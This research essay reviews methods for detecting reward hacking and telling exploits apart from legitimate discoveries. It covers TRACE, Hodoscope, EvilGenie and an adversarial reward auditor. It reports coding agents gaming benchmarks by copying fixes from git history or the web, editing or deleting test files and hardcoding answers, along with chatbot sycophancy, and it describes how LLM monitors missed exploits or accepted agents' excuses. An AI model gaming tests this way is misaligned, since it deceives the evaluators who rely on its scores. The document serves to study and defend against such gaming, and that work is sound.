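The same action can be legitimate in one project and an exploit in another. For example, TRACE's list of exploits includes searching the web for the exact problem and copying the solution. That defeats the purpose of an exam, but it may be what the customer would want in a work project.

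The models also erred more in judging intent than in noticing odd behavior. Some did not flag an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted it without noticing the problem. Others judged an agent's behavior acceptable when the agent admitted it was doing something inefficient, or classified an exploit as merely poor engineering.

### When exploits become normal

TRACE found that exploits stand out when they are rare. This is a problem for detectors that run during training, because an optimizer tends to repeat an exploit once it has found one, and the exploit may soon become the most common result. A detector that compares each output with other recent ones would have to catch the exploit before then.

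Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much time a detector would have. In this kind of training, a language model acts as a judge and scores responses against a written list of requirements, or *rubric*. Judges often have biases that a model in training can exploit, but researchers seldom know exactly when this starts. Wang and colleagues therefore planted the biases themselves:

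training reward = clean score + α × b.

An ordinary judge gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself.

Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities to date the first appearance of an exploit. One was the average gap between the training reward and the clean score. Since b is either 0 or 1, a gap of 0.2 means that 40% of the responses have the feature. The other was the share of high-scoring responses that used the feature. They defined the exploit's onset as the first training step at which both quantities, after smoothing, had passed their thresholds. Because any pair of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the onset step that came up most often.

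They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four biases on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health. Exploits appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On the instruction tasks, the model began to exploit the preference for particular words at step 116, for a particular format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478.

The onset came earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good responses. Wang and colleagues measured this with an *odds ratio*, calculated from the first 60 steps, before any exploit had appeared:

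odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful responses) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful ones).

A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. On the instruction tasks, the ratios were 1.09 for particular words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. Training that rewards good responses also reinforces whatever features those responses have. This would explain the order, although six runs are too few to be sure. If the pattern holds, the earliest exploits may be hard for an anomaly detector to catch, because they start out as ordinary features of good work.

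After the onset, exploits spread quickly. In every run but one, the frequency of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the preferred format, which the model produced less reliably. When Wang and colleagues asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

The exploits also made the model worse at following instructions. On a separate test of this skill, it scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

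A fixed reference set, such as the responses that Miao and colleagues collected before reinforcement learning, avoids the problem of exploits becoming normal. But an optimizer is supposed to move away from where it started, so the longer a successful search runs, the less its legitimate results may resemble the reference set, and the more of them a detector may flag. If the designers update the set to prevent this, they have to keep exploits out of it, which requires them to tell exploits from legitimate results, the task they hoped to automate.

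Wang and colleagues could date the onset because they had a clean score for every response. An unforeseen but legitimate improvement would raise the clean score without widening the gap between it and the flawed score, so the gap would separate exploits from discoveries in this experiment. Designers who have only a flawed scorer can't measure that gap. Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that looks for the onset using only the prompts, responses and rewards in the training logs, which is closer to what designers would have.

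### The missing discoveries

How much a detection score says about discoveries depends on the cases that the researchers compared with the exploits.

| Study | Comparison cases | Basis for treating them as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 36 traffic and COVID policies | True reward compared with other policies |
| Shihab and colleagues | About 1,700 episodes | Labels from three experts |
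| Miao and colleagues | Other responses from the same chatbots | No known pattern of exploitation, according to GPT-4 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 249 coding transcripts | Written as honest work, then checked by engineers |
| Wang and colleagues | Responses without the planted feature | A judge that looks for the feature |

None of the five studies has a separate set of unforeseen but legitimate solutions. TRACE comes closest to testing difficult benign cases, because Deshpande and colleagues wanted transcripts in which it takes some effort to see that nothing is wrong. But the instructions for writing them called for thorough work that followed best practice, with no shortcuts, which is nearly the opposite of solving a problem in a way nobody had thought of. The three best models each wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the benign transcripts, but that is little evidence of how they would treat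 a sound solution that looked like a shortcut.

Pan and colleagues' benchmark could include discoveries by accident, since it counts any policy with a high enough true reward as acceptable, however strangely the policy behaves. The episodes that Shihab and colleagues' experts labelled could include some too. Neither paper reports results for such cases separately. There is also reason to expect a detector that compares policies with a trusted one to handle these cases badly. The trusted policy is only moderately good, and any better policy must act differently in at least some situations. A large improvement may require a large departure, which the detector treats as suspicious.

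Adding a few discoveries to the comparison cases wouldn't be enough, because they would barely change the overall score. Suppose an optimizer produces 970 ordinary outputs, 20 exploits and 10 discoveries, and two detectors each flag 6% of the ordinary outputs. If the first also flags 6% of the discoveries, its overall false-alarm rate is 6%. If the second flags nine of the ten discoveries, its overall rate is still only about 7%. The two detectors would look almost equally good, although the second would mark nearly every discovery as a suspected exploit.

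A more informative test would measure AUROC with exploits as one class and only discoveries as the other. Lehman and colleagues' collection could supply some of the cases, such as the robot that walked on its elbows and the rule set that seemed too short to work.

One of Pan and colleagues' experiments contains the start of such a test. They trained programs to play Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river and scores points by shooting enemies. They rewarded the programs for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. The larger networks flew skilfully enough to survive much longer with fewer shots, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. Some of the other programs found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, so they survived without playing. Both behaviours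 would probably look unusual next to a policy that shot its way up the river, but only the second is an exploit. The detection benchmark covered only the traffic and COVID tasks, so it didn't test whether the detectors could distinguish these two behaviours.

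## How much work does ranking by unusualness save a human reviewer?

A detector that can't tell exploits from discoveries may still be useful if it brings both to a reviewer's attention early. Its value depends on how much the reviewer has to read before finding an exploit or a discovery. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measured this for transcripts of coding agents. Game developers have tried a similar approach to finding bugs.

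### From transcripts to a map

Hodoscope is a tool for finding unexpected behaviour in AI agents. It compares groups of transcripts, such as those of several models on the same benchmark, and shows which actions are unusually common in one group. It works as follows:

1. Split each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file, along with their results.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out the names of projects and files, so that reading part of a file looks much the same in any project.
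3. Convert each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings.
4. Use these numbers to place every action on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
5. For each group, estimate how densely its actions cover each part of the map.
6. Subtract the average density of the other groups.

For group g at point p, the last step gives

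Δ(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] Σ f_h(p),

where f is a group's density, K is the number of groups and the sum runs over all the groups h other than g. The map is red where the difference is positive and blue where it is negative. A reviewer looks for red clusters and clicks on a few points in each to read the original actions.

Suppose three optimizers have evolved walkers, and the density where the towers lie is 0.30 for the first optimizer and 0.02 and 0.04 for the other two. The first optimizer's density exceeds the average of the others by 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, so the towers show up in red. If the three densities were the same where the skippers lie, the skippers would be just as red.

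Hodoscope can also produce a list to read in order. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, it repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

score = w × (distance to the nearest action already on the list),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the density difference. The distance stops the list from filling up with copies of one action.

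### How soon the first exploit appears

Zhong and colleagues tested the list on three sets of transcripts that contained exploits:

- *Commit0* asks agents to rewrite code that has gone missing from real software projects. The team compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models.
- *ImpossibleBench* consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The team compared GPT-5's work on these with its work on the ordinary versions.
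- *SWE-bench* asks agents to fix known bugs in real software. The team compared a model called iQuest-Coder with four others.

They wrote a strict rule for each set to identify clear exploits, such as editing a test file, and recorded how far down the list the first one appeared. The table shows averages over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
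|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Outliers from the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Spread alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Reviewers using Hodoscope needed to read between 6 and 23 times fewer actions to find an exploit than reviewers sampling at random. The figures for random sampling are close to what we would expect from how often the exploits occur. On Commit0, for example, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions matched the rule, so a reviewer reading at random should find one after about six actions. The ranking saved the most work on ImpossibleBench because only 1.1% of actions matched there.

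The "spread alone" order drops the weight from the formula and always picks the action farthest from those already on the list. This is novelty as defined earlier, with the list as the set of earlier outputs. Zhong and colleagues write that it did worse than random sampling on two of the sets, but the averages they report are worse on all three, though results varied a great deal between runs. This is probably because the exploits were repetitive. An agent that has found a way to cheat may use it repeatedly, so its exploits form a dense cluster in a small part of the map. Random sampling is likely to hit a cluster that contains many actions, however little space it takes up. Sampling by spread picks from that cluster about as often as from any other area of the same size, and its early picks go to isolated actions near the edges of the map.

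Ranking outliers, meaning actions that fitted poorly into the other groups' clusters, had a similar weakness. It couldn't distinguish a one-off oddity from a habit peculiar to one model. It did worse than random sampling on SWE-bench, even though the team had used the correct answers to choose its best setting for each test set.

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two sets, a version that favoured the densest parts of the target group's own map did almost as well, so some of Hodoscope's success comes from looking at what an agent does often.

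The savings are less dramatic in minutes. If a reviewer takes half a minute per action, Hodoscope saves about 3 minutes in finding the first exploit on Commit0, 13 on SWE-bench and 44 on ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues also report that, with Hodoscope, the text read before the first exploit was always less than 5% of an average transcript. But by their figures, random sampling would have required reading only about 9% of a transcript on Commit0 and 36% on SWE-bench, so much of that saving comes from reading single actions instead of whole transcripts.

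Most of the actions a reviewer reads are still harmless, or at least not clear exploits. The first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list contained an average of 5.6 exploits on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. Hodoscope deliberately moves on to other kinds of behaviour after listing one kind, so very high counts would be unlikely.

The rankings also show only when an exploit appears, and a reviewer may not recognise it immediately. In the team's own case studies, each finding took under ten minutes and no more than 12 actions. However, the reviewers had built the tool, and two had helped create ImpossibleBench, so someone with less experience might need longer.

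### The answers in the version history

Hodoscope's most important result was a previously unreported flaw in the Commit0 benchmark. Commit0 removes most of the code from a project and asks an agent to write it again, but the agent's copy still included the project's version history, which contained the original code. An agent could list the earlier versions with *git log*, find the missing code and copy it back. On the map, these commands formed a cluster that was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the other models.

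OpenHands, which runs Commit0 as part of an index of coding models, fixed the flaw by giving agents a copy without the history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points.

The evidence about those four is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks and each of the four models solved two fewer after the repair. A difference of two tasks between runs could partly be chance, and one of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, became faster after the repair. MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and took almost four times as long, as we would expect if it had been copying before the repair.

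The SWE-bench transcripts contained the same kind of exploit. iQuest-Coder's developers had used outdated copies of the benchmark, whose version history included the bug fixes. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the *git log* action from a transcript in which the agent found the fix this way, and asked whether anything looked suspicious. The model's answer described the action as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem immediately after they described the known exploit.

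The first answer is understandable, because programmers often read a project's history to learn why the code looks as it does. The command is an exploit here only because the history contains the solution and the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can work it out. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this exploit may not have been in the model's training data. They tried only one transcript, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would make this mistake. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, their post announcing the tool, adds that language-model monitors often accepted an agent's excuses for cheating.

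A map can show a reviewer patterns that aren't visible in a single action. One use of *git log* looks innocent, but a cluster of them in one model's work gives the reviewer reason to check what that model is getting from the history. TRACE found that comparing transcripts in groups helped language models in a similar way.

Once a person has identified an exploit, an automatic judge can look for more examples. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI agent checked 731 of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's transcripts on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark to decide whether the model had retrieved a known answer. The agent found that the model had searched the version history for the fix in 9% of the transcripts and found it on the public web in 57%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score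 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Zhong and colleagues also added six examples of exploits found with Hodoscope to a judge's instructions. This raised the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini from 61.9% to 68.4% and that of GPT-4.1 from 67.9% to 71.2%. But the AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, fell from 96.7% to 92.6%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of exploits this judge caught dropped from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led it to focus on those particular exploits and miss others.

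### What the comparison misses

Someone has to choose at least two suitable groups for Hodoscope to compare. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that if an exploit is equally common in every group, the densities cancel and the advantage over random sampling shrinks. If every model in a comparison looked up answers on the web, the lookups might therefore not stand out. Adding an older model could provide a contrast. In Cursor's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when the company cut off access to the history and the web, which suggests that it rarely depended on them.

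Hodoscope may also miss very rare exploits, because an exploit that appears in only one run may not form a visible cluster. The same would be true of a discovery that an optimizer made only once, such as the digital organism that learned to count its steps. Hodoscope is therefore better suited to finding new behavior that recurs than a result that appears once.

Zhong and colleagues intentionally leave people to judge whether a cluster shows misbehaviour. A red cluster might mean only that one model tends to debug differently. They argue that what counts as misbehaviour can vary between settings, so a tool that classified the clusters would have to make assumptions about it. This is consistent with the argument about the two teams and the tower. Their tests measured only how soon exploits appeared, not whether a reviewer would find discoveries as quickly.

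### Curious agents as game testers

Video-game companies employ people to find bugs by playing unfinished games, but a large game has more places and moves than these testers can try. Researchers have therefore trained agents to explore games by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, released 320 agents into a map 500 metres square, with walls to climb, lifts and gaps to jump. An agent's reward for reaching a place was

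R = 0.5 × (1 − N / 500),

where N is the number of earlier visits by any of the agents. In about 24 hours they covered around 90% of the map. They found bugs that the researchers, who worked at Electronic Arts, had planted, such as a section of wall that characters could walk through. They also found some that nobody had planned. In one place, a character could get stuck between two objects until the simulated physics threw it into the sky.

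Novelty led the agents to these places, but it didn't identify the bugs. The researchers had marked the edge of the playable area and some regions that players should not be able to enter. The system saved the paths that crossed these boundaries, so the researchers could concentrate on paths that broke a rule they had set in advance.

Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, later measured how much a record of intended play helps. They planted bugs in a similar map, chose four places that were hard to reach, and recorded six demonstrations of the intended route to each. Their agents earned rewards both for imitating the demonstrations and for being curious, and the balance between the two varied from one attempt to the next.

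The curiosity reward was the error of a neural network trained to predict another network's output for each situation. The error fell as situations became familiar, so places near the demonstrated routes ended up with low rewards. After training, the system selected the attempts that had favoured the curiosity reward and reached the goal, then highlighted those with a high average error. These routes differed greatly from the intended one.

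| Reward | Situations explored | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying mix of curiosity and imitation | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed, equal mix | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity alone | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |
| Imitation alone | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |

The system explored the most when driven by curiosity alone and found ten bugs, but it highlighted only three of them for the designers. Without demonstrations, it could not distinguish a suspicious route from normal play. The demonstrations provided information about the designers' intentions, much as the trusted policy did in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

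The counts cover only bugs, so they don't show how many harmless routes the designers would also have to watch. Some routes could be hard to classify as bugs or harmless. When Sestini and colleagues tried the method on a level based on the game Doom, it highlighted a hidden path near the demonstrated one. A hidden path could be a mistake, but designers also hide paths on purpose for players to find. The method can also miss bugs that are very far from the demonstrations.

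In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used a stricter form of novelty to look for ways of scoring that exploited weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an unfinished version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Twenty runs of an ordinary optimizer found only two kinds of shot. The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had used the same type of shot from within 2 metres. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer.

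When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Those exploits were still present because the experiment used an old version of the game. The method can't distinguish an exploit from a scoring strategy the designers intended, so the researchers say people still have to review the results. Agents also unexpectedly scored without shooting, and the program at first failed to store these goals because it recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot.

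Agents can find unfamiliar situations without finding bugs. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) found that two cooperating agents explored more of a game than one, in less time, but it didn't count bugs. In another project, Wuji, agents that balanced exploration with progress through the game helped find three new bugs, which the developers confirmed. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Wuji recognised bugs with four explicit checks based on 1,349 real bugs. As in the other projects, exploration produced candidates, and a separate step had to identify which were bugs.

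### How a filter changes the odds

An invented example shows what a reviewer can expect from a filter for unusual results. Suppose an optimizer produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are exploits and 10 are discoveries. The filter flags 80% of each and 2% of the ordinary outputs.

| | All outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 100 (1%) | 80 (28%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Discoveries | 10 (0.1%) | 8 (2.8%) | 2 (0.02%) |
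| Ordinary outputs | 9,890 (98.9%) | 198 (69%) | 9,692 (99.8%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 286 | 9,714 |

The filter reduces the reading needed to find 80 exploits from about 8,000 outputs to 286. Among all outputs, one in 100 is an exploit and one in 1,000 is a discovery. Among the flagged outputs, about one in four is an exploit and one in 36 is a discovery.

But exploits still outnumber discoveries by ten to one among the flagged results. The filter has made both 28 times more common, so a flag doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. The ratio would change only if the filter caught exploits and discoveries at different rates. If it caught 80% of exploits but only 40% of discoveries, the ratio would be 20 to 1. The detection studies don't report separate rates for discoveries, so nobody can calculate this ratio for their detectors.

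The reviewer spends most of their time on the 198 ordinary outputs. Computer security has the same problem, because break-ins are rare compared with normal activity. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting such rare events. In the example, a filter that caught every exploit and discovery would raise the exploits' share of the flagged outputs only from 28% to 32%. A filter that still caught 80% of them but cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 74%.

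Such a low rate may be hard to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that most detectors of unusual network activity raise false alarms for around 1 in 100 harmless events, and that few get as low as 1 in 1,000. Even a filter with no false alarms would flag 80 exploits and 8 discoveries, which a reviewer would still have to tell apart.

### The cost of discarding what is flagged

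Designers who have no time to read the 286 outputs could discard them all. In the example, this would remove 80 exploits, but also eight of the ten discoveries. The remaining 9,714 outputs would contain 20 exploits and two discoveries, so there would still be ten exploits for every discovery. That might be acceptable to someone who wants reliable walkers of a familiar kind, but someone who ran the search hoping for a discovery would lose most of them.

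Discarding strange results can lose useful ones, as in one of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected. A six-legged robot walked on its elbows in an experiment that built up a wide range of gaits, so that a robot with broken legs or motors could find another way to walk. A filter that discarded strange gaits would have removed the ones most likely to help a badly damaged robot.

More capable judges can also flag legitimate work. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested programs written by language models to speed up calculations on graphics processors. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, checked for programs that were fast only because they exploited the test data, and agreed on six. The researchers read the code and found that four were exploits and two were legitimate programs tailored to inputs of a particular size, which is standard practice. Six cases are too few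 to estimate an error rate, and neither legitimate program was a discovery, but discarding all six would have removed two sound results.

In October 1983, many of a satellite's ozone readings over Antarctica fell below its quality-control limit. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, recounts that the satellite's data team noticed the rise in flagged readings and first suspected a faulty sensor. The only public ground measurements from the region at the time, taken at the South Pole, seemed to confirm this because they showed much more ozone. But the satellite's readings elsewhere were normal, which a faulty sensor could not easily explain. The low readings were real and are now among the early evidence of the ozone hole.

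## Which further checks can classify a flagged result?

The quality-control limit marked the ozone readings as unusual, but the satellite team needed other evidence to find out why. A reviewer also needs other evidence to explain a flagged walker. Several checks can provide it, and each is prone to different kinds of error.

### Tests the optimizer has not seen

The simplest check on a program tuned to pass certain tests is to run it on *held-out tests* that the optimizer never saw. A program that has memorised the answers should fail them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well this works on coding agents. They gave each agent 154 hard problems from programming contests, along with some of the tests and the script that runs them. The agents could read and edit these files, so cheating was easy. For each problem, the researchers held back 30% of the tests, up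 to ten.

The researchers also flagged any agent that edited or deleted the test files, and had language models judge each solution from the problem statement and the final code. They then reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

Three agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, produced 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test.

| What the reviewers found | Solutions |
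|---|---|
| Exploit, such as writing in the expected answers | 7 |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Legitimate, but too slow | 3 |
| Legitimate, but missed an unusual case | 1 |

Five of the seven exploits came from nine badly posed problems, whose tests rejected some correct answers or contained mistakes. On the 145 well-posed problems, two exploits, three shortcuts and four honest attempts failed at least one held-out test. The honest attempts each failed only one, so the number of failures may help to distinguish them from the exploits and shortcuts.

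Held-out tests can also miss bad solutions. Three of Anthropic's solutions used shortcuts that passed every visible and held-out test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Held-out tests drawn from the same collection as the visible tests have the same gaps in coverage.

Checking for edits was even less informative. Google's agent deleted the test script in five or six runs (the paper gives both figures), apparently to tidy up, and changed it in one other, but its solution was correct every time.

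The language-model judges did best. On the well-posed problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known exploit or shortcut. But the comparison included only 12 bad solutions, and the researchers only spot-checked the unflagged solutions, so they could have missed an exploit that got past every method. Gabor and colleagues also note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger software projects. In a contest, by contrast, the judge can read a problem statement that describes almost everything the designers want.

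For the walkers, a held-out test might use a new patch of ground. The tower would pass, because it falls just as far there. The skipper might fail on a slope if its gait worked only on flat ground. Held-out tests can detect outputs tuned to particular cases, but they miss the tower because it exploits the scoring rule, which is the same in every case.

### Repairing the suspected flaw

To catch the tower exploit, the designers have to change the rule. They decide what the flaw might be, fix it and score the same output again. If the score falls sharply, the output depended on whatever they changed. The same reasoning was behind AlphaEvolve's repaired scorers and the rerun of Commit0 without the version history.

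Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how specific such a repair can be. Researchers evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Some networks scored highly while ignoring most of what they sensed, because food and poison always alternated and a network could succeed by reversing its last choice. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

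A program's suspicious score may come from another program's exploit. GenProg, which evolved repairs for faulty programs, scored them by comparing their output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the scorer then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. Restoring the files and scoring each program separately would show which ones produce output that matches the targets.

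Rerunning the whole search after fixing a simulator's bugs can show that the task is possible without them, but it is little evidence of whether a particular earlier result was sound. Karl Sims found that some of his swimming creatures gained energy from errors in the simulator by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator approximated motion one time step at a time, and its errors built up when parts moved fast. Some jumpers knocked their own corners together, and the simulator threw them into the air. After Sims fixed both bugs, the creatures evolved other ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

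A score that collapses after a repair is usually stronger evidence of an exploit than a score that holds up is of a discovery, because the designers may have repaired the wrong flaw. Suppose 50% of exploits and 5% of discoveries lose their score after a repair. If exploits and discoveries were equally likely beforehand, a collapse raises the probability of an exploit from 50% to 91%, but a score that holds up lowers it only to 34%. Krcah's jumping creatures kept their high scores after his repair because they had found another loophole.

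The 5% matters too. If the designers let every body settle before the test, as Sims did, they would catch the tower. But a skipper that balances only while moving, like a bicycle, would also fall over and might never get up.

### Measuring the result in another way

A second simulator or a physical test can show whether a score depends on errors in the original simulator. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved gaits for a four-legged robot and scored them on the distance covered in ten seconds, almost the same task as the walkers'. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. The distances on the real robot had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits must have worked much better than others.

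The simulator was poor at predicting how feet slip. Its small errors also mattered more for gaits in which the robot was often off balance. The researchers tried 5,500 combinations of settings in both the simulator and the real world and found a region where many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both.

Physical tests are slow, so Mouret and colleagues made only about ten in each search and used them to predict which other gaits would behave the same way in reality as in simulation. The search then favoured gaits that scored well and were likely to transfer. They used novelty to choose what to test: every 20 generations, they ran the gait most different from the rest of the population on the robot to see whether it worked. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that this approach found a gait that covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, with 11 tests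 on the robot.

A physical test confirmed an unusual result for NASA's evolved antenna. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, evolved bent-wire antennas for three small satellites. Their simulator treated the satellite's surface as an infinite plane to save time. In one of their two searches, they scored each design several times with small random changes to the wires and kept the worst score, so that a design could not depend on perfect manufacturing.

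The best design from this search had a strange, organic-looking shape that Lohn and colleagues thought an expert would be unlikely to produce. They built it and tested it in a chamber that absorbs stray radio reflections, and they report that it met the mission's requirements. The physical test still needed interpretation, because one measurement, of how much signal the antenna reflected back, was slightly over the limit. They attributed this to a mismatch with the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once they corrected the mismatch.

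According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the requirements for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission changed during testing, and the team adapted its search to produce new designs. One of these designs went into space on all three of the mission's satellites in March 2006. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, by Hornby, Lohn and Linden, describes it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

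An independent measurement must not share the flaw being exploited. If the designers physically built the tower, it would fall over and its top would land 18 m away. The skipper could do worse, because it is the kind of unbalanced walker that simulators handle badly. If it covered only 12 m on real ground, a physical test of distance would rank the exploit above the discovery.

### Proving the result

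A proof can cover every possible case, which a set of tests usually cannot. In the AlphaEvolve study, AlphaProof supplied computer-checked proofs for some of the constructions. A checked proof shows that a statement is true, but someone still has to check that it is the right statement.

Researchers used GenProg to repair a sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and this passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Someone could easily write a correct proof that the program's output is always in order, but it would miss this failure because the statement proved leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

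A simple calculation can at least rule out particular exploits of the walkers' scorer. If a rigid body 2 m tall topples once without sliding, no part of it can land much more than 2 m from its base. A single fall therefore can't explain how a skipper of that height reached 18 m, though the skipper could still have exploited something else.

### Comparing the result with human preferences

Designers who can't describe what they want may still be able to choose the better of two outputs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used such choices to look for exploits of a chatbot's reward model. Each prompt had one response that people preferred and one that people rejected. In the reward model's internal representation, the line from the rejected response to the preferred one shows roughly how people want responses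 to change.

The method compares a new response with this pair:

- C is the cosine of the angle between two changes: from the rejected response to the preferred one, and from the rejected response to the new one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- G = max(0, (R_new − R_preferred) / |R_preferred − R_rejected|) is how far the new response's reward (R_new) exceeds the preferred one's.
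- S = (1 − C) × G is the suspicion score.

A response gets a high S if it earns an unusually large reward by changing in a direction that people did not choose.

Suppose the designers of the walkers prefer a steady body that covers 10 m to a stumbling one that covers 6 m. For both the tower and the skipper, G is (18 − 10) / (10 − 6) = 2. If C is 0.1 for the tower and 0.3 for the skipper, S is 1.8 for the tower and 1.4 for the skipper. Both are suspicious, even the skipper, because skipping differs from ordinary walking in more than steadiness.

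Beigi and colleagues used S only to choose training examples for a classifier, the *auditor*. They trained one chatbot, the *hacker*, to earn high rewards while evading the auditor, and the auditor kept learning from the hacker's responses. They then trained other chatbots, multiplying the reward for each response by a power of the auditor's estimate of how likely the response was to be genuine. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

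| Behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, such as dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length of a response, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Exploiting visible coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The auditor greatly reduced all three kinds of exploit. The chatbot remained almost as helpful as with the ordinary reward and solved slightly more coding problems on held-out tests. Exploits of coding tests were still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

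The auditor's average AUROC as a detector was 82%. It was 78% when the training examples were chosen by excess reward alone and 70% when they were chosen by direction alone, so the comparison with human preferences contributed less than the size of the reward. The paper also reports error rates of 4–9%, which would imply an AUROC of at least 85%, so those rates must come from different test cases.

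The auditor also had trouble with unfamiliar exploits. When trained on either sycophancy or excessive length, it detected the other with an AUROC of 75–77%, but its AUROC for exploits of coding tests was only 55–58%.

Most of the evidence concerns familiar good responses. In one comparison, the auditor estimated the probability that each response was genuine, averaging 0.89 for 500 genuine responses and 0.21 for 500 exploits. But the genuine responses were ones that people had already preferred, and a discovery has no such record. In a harder test, the researchers chose genuine responses that departed from the preferred direction and exploits that followed it, and the auditor's AUROC fell only to 79%. This suggests that the auditor would not automatically reject a discovery for changing in a new direction, although a response can do that without being a new kind of solution.

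The method also depends on people judging the examples correctly. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss faults that come from the preference data. If people had preferred the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, the method would have treated that trick as progress.

### Did it work for the usual reason?

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks at how a result came about. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what an AI system knows but does not report.

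In his example, an AI system predicts what cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. The designers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and look for an explanation of how the system makes its predictions in those cases. When the system makes the same prediction in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies. If a thief has tampered with the cameras, the picture looks normal but the reason for it is different. An ordinary anomaly detector might compare the pictures and find nothing unusual.

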